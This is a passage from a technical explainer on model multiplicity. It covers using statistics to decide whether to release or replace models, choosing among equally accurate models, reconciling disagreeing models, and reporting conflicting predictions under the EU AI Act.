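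The model is still useful for working out how much a set of passes should change the developer's mind. In terms of odds,

odds that a cleared candidate is acceptable = odds before testing × (share of acceptable candidates cleared / share of unacceptable candidates cleared)

With Pollanen's error rates, each independent test passed multiplies the odds that a candidate is acceptable by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. A candidate starting from odds of 1 to 100 needs eight passes to reach 99%, while one starting from even odds needs four. Correlation between tests also matters less when the odds start even, since eight passes at a correlation of 0.3 still bring the candidate to almost 99%. The very large numbers of tests in the earlier table therefore apply to a pool in which nearly every candidate is unacceptable, and a developer with a few carefully built candidates may need far fewer.

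The developer has to justify the even odds, however, without using the same evidence twice. If it used these tests during development to discard weaker candidates, the survivors' passes are already part of the reason for thinking well of them. The developer should also repeat the calculation for a range of correlations, such as 0.1 to 0.5, and see whether the decision changes. A decision that holds only at 0.1 is weak, and even one that holds across the range could be wrong, because the true correlation may lie outside it.

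### Requirements that a candidate must meet separately

An r-of-k rule suits several imperfect tests of one requirement, but Pollanen warns against using it to waive mandatory requirements. For example, suppose again that half of the 1,000 requests are about scams and half are about poisons. All of A's 50 failures concern scams, while B has 20 failures on scams and 30 on poisons. The developer splits the test by topic and allows 25 failures on each half.

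| | Scam test | Poison test | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 failures, fails | 0 failures, passes | 1 of 2 |
| **B** | 20 failures, passes | 30 failures, fails | 1 of 2 |

If one model passes only the poison test and another passes only the scam test, a rule that requires one pass releases both models, and a rule that requires two rejects both. A count of passes doesn't show which tests a model passed, just as a score doesn't show which items it got right. A developer that considers poisons the more serious danger therefore has to make the poison test mandatory, whatever it decides about scams.

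*Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) uses mandatory requirements to choose among models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open. Each model must give the same outputs before and after conversion for the target device, respond within a deadline, and recognize at least half of the open eyes and at least half of the closed ones under every difficult condition tested. Good results elsewhere can't make up for failing a requirement, so it is possible that no model qualifies.

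Mandatory requirements share the drawback of any pass-all gate. With ten of them, each checked by one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, 40% of acceptable candidates will fail at least one if the errors are independent. The developer can reduce this loss without waiving any requirement by checking each one with three tests and requiring at least two passes. If the three tests err independently, the false-alarm rate for each requirement falls from 5% to 0.7% and the miss rate from 30% to 22%, and 93% of acceptable candidates pass the gate instead of 60%.

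## Choosing between models that tie, or replacing one with another

When more than one candidate passes every test in a release gate, the developer has to choose between them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see this as an opportunity, because the developer can pick the fairest, most robust or most easily explained of several equally accurate models. A lender, for instance, could choose a model that relies mainly on facts people can change, so that rejected applicants have a realistic way to succeed next time. Black and colleagues also argue that American lending law encourages lenders to choose the fairer model. A lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group if an alternative would meet its business need equally well with less disparity, and an equally accurate model may be such an alternative.

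The same freedom makes individual decisions harder to justify. If a lender rejects someone whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, it can't use accuracy to defend its choice of model. Black and colleagues report the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one. That rebuts an applicant's claim to a right to the loan, but it doesn't give the applicant a reason for the rejection. The lender can give a reason if it chose its model to narrow a gap between groups, but not if it took whichever model finished training first.

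Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, find that a model picked at random from the near-best ones is much less fair than the fairest of them. But their calculation covers every possible way of assigning yes-or-no predictions to the data, including many that no training method would produce. They also cite work that questions whether models found by searching for the fairest one stay fairer on new data.

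### Comparing tied models by severity and by group

To choose between A and B, reviewers need to read only the 100 unsafe replies (50 from each model), not all 2,000 replies. They should include the 20 requests that both models fail, because one model may merely name a poison where the other explains how to make it. Suppose the reviewers don't know which model wrote which reply, and grade them like this:

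| Severity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 38 | 33 |
| Serious | 11 | 11 |
| Severe | 1 | 6 |

If the seven severe replies all came from different requests, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125 for the six-to-one split. That is too weak to show that A is safer, but it is enough to break a tie, since choosing A doesn't lower the overall score. If the developer wants firmer evidence, it can write several hundred more requests like those that drew the severe replies and run both models on them.

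The developer can compare the models on groups of items in the same way. In an earlier version of the example, all of A's failures concern scams, while B fails on 30 poison requests. If the models were equally good on poisons, a split as uneven as 30 to 0 would occur about twice in a billion tests.

A developer that compares enough groups will eventually find a difference even where none exists. Suppose the 60 disagreements fall evenly into ten topics, and chance alone decides which model fails on each request. With six disagreements in a topic, McNemar's test is significant at the 5% level only if the same model fails in all six. This will happen in at least one of the ten topics about 21% of the time. If the developer also divides the requests by language, length, writing style and the user's apparent age, with ten groups in each division, the chance of at least one false positive rises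 to about 70%, assuming the divisions are unrelated.

The developer can avoid this by writing down its criteria, in order of importance, before it sees the results. If it wants to examine all ten topics, it can allow each a tenth of the 5% risk, but a topic then needs a split of at least nine to zero. The test would need about 1,500 requests just to supply nine disagreements per topic. A surprising difference that turns up later is still worth following up if the developer checks it on new requests.

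Even when one model scores higher than another, the difference can be due to chance. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four image-recognition networks on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Accuracy on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16 percentage points between copies of one network, but the sets of images were small, and copies that did well on one set often did worse on another. By the study's main criterion, only two of the 1,000 copies were distinguishably worse than the best copy of the same network trained on the same kind of image.

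That criterion is lenient because it requires only that the confidence intervals of two scores overlap. McNemar's test detected many more differences. For one network trained on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. But the researchers had chosen the best copy by its score, which exaggerates its lead.

### Replacing a model already in service

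Now suppose A is in service and the developer is considering replacing it with B. On the test, B passes 30 requests that A fails and fails 30 that A passes. If future requests resemble the test, the swap would produce about 30,000 new successes and 30,000 new failures per million requests, although the 95% interval for the new failures runs from about 21,000 to 42,500.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that companies try to reduce such churn because it can disrupt systems built around the earlier model without making predictions more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced a small network with a larger one. On chest X-rays, average accuracy changed only from 83.0% to 82.8%, but in about 5% of cases the 50 copies went from all agreeing to not all agreeing, or the reverse.

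A developer can check a replacement in five steps:

1. Rerun the requests on which A fails, including failures that users have reported.
2. Run the whole test on both models and list the requests on which only B fails.
3. Review these new failures, starting with the most severe.
4. Compare their number with a limit fixed in advance, and set a much lower limit for severe ones.
5. Test B again with all the filters, standing instructions and monitoring that it will have in use.

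Rerunning only A's 50 known failures on B would be misleading. B handles 30 of them safely, so it would seem to fix 60% of the problem without causing any new failures.

Some of the new failures will be noise. In the example, two runs of A differ on 20 requests, so a second run of A would show about 10 new failures and about 10 repairs. The developer should therefore compare B's 30 new failures with 10 rather than with zero. To find out which of the 30 persist, it can run each of those requests ten more times on both models. This takes 600 replies, fewer than one run of the full test on one model. The developer should judge by the new runs alone, because it selected these requests for their results in the first run.

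The limit on severe failures also needs a large test, since finding none in 1,000 requests is still compatible with about 3,000 per million.

Retesting the safeguards can change the verdict. If A's failures all involve scams and B's new ones all involve poisons, the scam filter from the earlier example already stops 24 of the 30 unsafe replies that the swap would remove, but none of the 30 that it would add. Users would therefore be spared six unsafe replies and receive 30 new ones.

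### What a limit on new failures costs

A limit on new failures can block a model that is better overall. Suppose the developer allows at most 20 new failures. Model D fails on 30 requests, five of which A also fails, so it fixes 45 of A's failures and adds 25 new ones. Model E fails on 50 requests, 45 of which A also fails, so it fixes five and adds five. The limit blocks D and allows E, although D gives 20 fewer unsafe replies than E.

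Such a limit favours models that resemble the one in service. If a candidate's failures were independent of A's, about 95% of them would be new, so to replace A it could have at most 21 failures in total, less than half as many as A. The order of release also matters, because the limit that stops B from replacing A would have stopped A from replacing B if B had come first.

The reason for a limit is that users have learned to work around A's weaknesses and the developer has built safeguards against them, while B's weaknesses are less familiar. This reason weakens as the developer studies B. A sensible compromise is to block the release if severe new failures exceed a firm limit, but only require a review if other new failures exceed theirs. Reviewers could then approve D if its 25 new failures turned out to be minor.

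Changes can also add up over several replacements, even if each replacement stays within a set limit. If each of five replacements in a row fixes the responses to ten requests and breaks the responses to ten others, the last model could fail on 50 requests that the original handled safely. The developer should therefore compare each candidate with an older model as well as with the current one.

### Answering only when several models agree

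A developer can run several models instead of choosing one, use their answer only when they all agree, and leave the other cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten copies. The potential gain depended on the task. The 50 copies of one network trained on blood cells gave conflicting diagnoses for only 1.2% of images, while those of another trained on breast ultrasounds conflicted on half.

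A simple calculation shows why the method works. Suppose a certain share of all possible copies would diagnose disease from a given image, and that the developer draws its copies at random:

| Share of copies that diagnose disease | Two single copies contradict each other | Five copies all agree | Two groups of five give opposite diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 95% | almost never |
| 90% | 18% | 59% | 0.001% |
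| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

Contradictions nearly disappear, but most divided cases also go unanswered. In the middle row, people would have to decide 41% of the time, even though nine in ten copies give the same diagnosis.

The researchers measured how often a second group of the same size confirmed a diagnosis. Using groups of ten instead of single copies raised this rate in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and image type, by up to 2.6 percentage points. The gains look small partly because a diagnosis counts as unconfirmed when the second group abstains. This may also explain the two exceptions, both on breast ultrasounds, where copies often disagreed. The groups were generally more accurate than single copies on the images they diagnosed.

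The main drawbacks are the extra computing and human work. With language models, two acceptable replies rarely have the same wording, so the developer also needs a grader to decide whether they agree. The grader's mistakes affect which cases reach a person.

### Correcting models where they disagree

Abstaining leaves people to settle each disagreement. *Reconciliation* settles many at once by checking which model fits the known outcomes better. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested a method by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein for two models that predict probabilities. It works as follows:

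1. Find the cases where the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount, ε.
2. Separate the cases where one model gives the higher probability from those where the other does.
3. In each group, compare the models' average probabilities with the share of cases in which the event happened.
4. Where a model's average is clearly wrong, shift its predictions for that group by the size of the error.
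5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a chosen share, α, of all cases.

Suppose one model predicts an average repayment rate of 70% for 400 of 10,000 loan applicants, another predicts 50%, and 52% actually repay. The first model's average is 18 percentage points too high, so the method lowers its predictions for this group by that amount. This reduces the model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.18², or about 0.032, within the group and by about 0.0013 over all applicants.

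Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proved that every correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by at least αε²/16. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. For two models each with a Brier score of 0.2, an ε of 10 points and an α of 5%, the guarantee allows up to 12,800 corrections. Behzad and colleagues found that the method finished quickly on five datasets and left the two models with almost identical predictions.

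The method corrects the average prediction for a group, but some of the 400 applicants may still get a worse prediction than before. It also needs outcomes to compare with the predictions and probabilities it can adjust, so it is better suited to a filter or a reply grader than to a model that writes replies.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) extends the idea to sets of 25 models. Its program repeatedly takes the pairs of models that disagree most and moves the worse model of each pair towards both the known outcomes and the average prediction of all 25. It keeps a correction only if the correction reduces the error on data set aside for this check. The next table shows the relative changes in disagreement and accuracy. Two models count as disagreeing when their probabilities differ by more than 5 points, and accuracy is compared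 with that of averaging the 25 predictions.

| Dataset | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −99.7% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| Reoffending | −99.8% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement, but it was no more accurate overall than picking the model that had done best on the set-aside data. Its benefit is that each person's prediction depends much less on which model is chosen.

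Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share, because such a bias causes no disagreement. They add a second method that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases. This brought predictions closer to those outcomes, but on its own it reduced accuracy on all four datasets. A third method assumes a training label is an error if the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it, and flips the label. This is risky because when the label is right and the models are all wrong, flipping it removes the evidence of their mistake.

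### Training models so that they agree

Eaton and colleagues ask when separately trained models will agree without any later correction. Their mathematical results start from a simple identity. For two models that predict numbers,

average squared difference between the models = 2 × (error of the first + error of the second − 2 × error of their average)

where error means average squared error. If the right value is 1 and the models predict 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the error of their average, 0.7, is 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.20 − 0.18), or 0.04, which is indeed the square of the 0.2 between them. It follows that if averaging two models would hardly reduce the error, they must already be close to each other.

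One application is *stacking*, which trains several models and then fits a formula that combines their predictions. If two teams each stack k models independently, the expected squared difference between their results is at most four times the drop in error from stacking 2k models instead of k. For example, if the error is 0.100 with ten models and 0.098 with 20, the expected squared difference between two stacks of ten is at most 0.008, so the typical gap is at most about 0.09. Eaton and colleagues suggest doubling the number of models until the error stops falling much. They prove similar results for three other training methods, including neural networks, provided that training finds nearly the best network of a given size.

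These guarantees concern agreement, and two models can agree closely while both are inaccurate. Agreement isn't always desirable either. Black and colleagues point out that when lenders use different models, one may accept an applicant whom another rejects. If all the lenders' models agreed, an applicant rejected by mistake would be rejected by every lender.

### Errors that cross-checking cannot find

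Making models agree also weakens disagreement as a warning sign. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, observe that when only two answers are possible, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A check that looks only for disagreement therefore finds this share of the faulty items:

share found = items that exactly one model fails / items that at least one model fails

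Comparing A and B finds 60 of the 80 requests that at least one of them fails, or 75%. Both models fail the other 20, and the check can't distinguish these from the 920 that both handle safely. A developer that uses only A and keeps B as a check finds a smaller share, because B disagrees on only 30 of A's 50 failures, or 60%. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. If the developer brought A and B into closer agreement, so that each still failed 50 requests but they disagreed on only six, the check would find six of the 53 requests that at least one model failed, or 11%.

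The check finds slightly more faulty items when each item has more possible answers. If the results came from the four-option quiz imagined earlier, A and B would give different answers to 68 items, so the check would find 68 of the 80 faulty ones. Adding models can help more. In the safety results of Mishra and colleagues, comparing all seven models would have flagged 96% of the prompts on which at least one failed.

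Copies of one model are a much weaker check. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the disagreement between independently trained copies should roughly equal their error rate. For yes-or-no answers, this would mean that two copies share half of their failures and that comparing them finds two thirds of the items that at least one gets wrong. Comparison was much less effective in their own X-ray tests, where the best of 50 copies was wrong 16.8% of the time but two copies picked at random disagreed only 3.3% of the time. Comparing two of these copies would therefore find at most 18% of the cases that at least one got wrong. The copies were hardly independent, since they all started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same images.

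### Telling users about conflicting predictions

A developer that finds conflicts could also report them to deployers, the organizations that use its system. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that European law gives providers a reason to do so. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used to judge job applicants, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Other parts of the Act require providers to document accuracy for "specific persons" and, when appropriate, to tell deployers how the system performs for those people. Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if equally accurate models disagree about a person, none of them can predict reliably for that person, however accurate they are overall.

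They propose two measures for yes-or-no predictions. The *conflict ratio* of a case is the share of comparable models that give the less common answer. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 50%, when they are evenly split. If 13 of 20 models would invite an applicant to an interview and seven would not, the ratio is 35%. The *δ-ambiguity* of a dataset is the share of its cases whose conflict ratio is greater than a chosen level, δ. Among the four invented models P, Q, R and S, five of the six items have some conflict, so δ-ambiguity is 83% when δ is zero, the same as ordinary ambiguity. Only item 2, on which the models split two against two, has a ratio above 25%, so δ-ambiguity falls to 17% when δ is 25%.

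A deployer could use the conflict ratio to decide which cases a person should review. Calculating it doesn't require the right answer, so it also works on new applicants. The provider does have to train alternative models, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend varying both the training data and the settings. In a test on reoffending data, 48% of cases had conflicts among 500 simple decision trees, compared with 52% among the complete set of more than two million. But a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the provider didn't train a model that would have disagreed. Including models that few people would call tied can also inflate the ratio. In an experiment on predicting employment, the set could include models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which was right 77.6% of the time.

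The legal argument is a proposal by Frohnapfel and colleagues, not settled law. The AI Act doesn't mention conflicting models, and its provisions on "specific persons" also mention groups of persons, so a provider could argue that reporting accuracy by group is enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues call their measures one possible way to comply, and say that asking deployers to act on conflict ratios goes beyond what the Act requires. They expect technical standards, which were unfinished when they wrote, to determine how providers must measure performance. An amending law has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).
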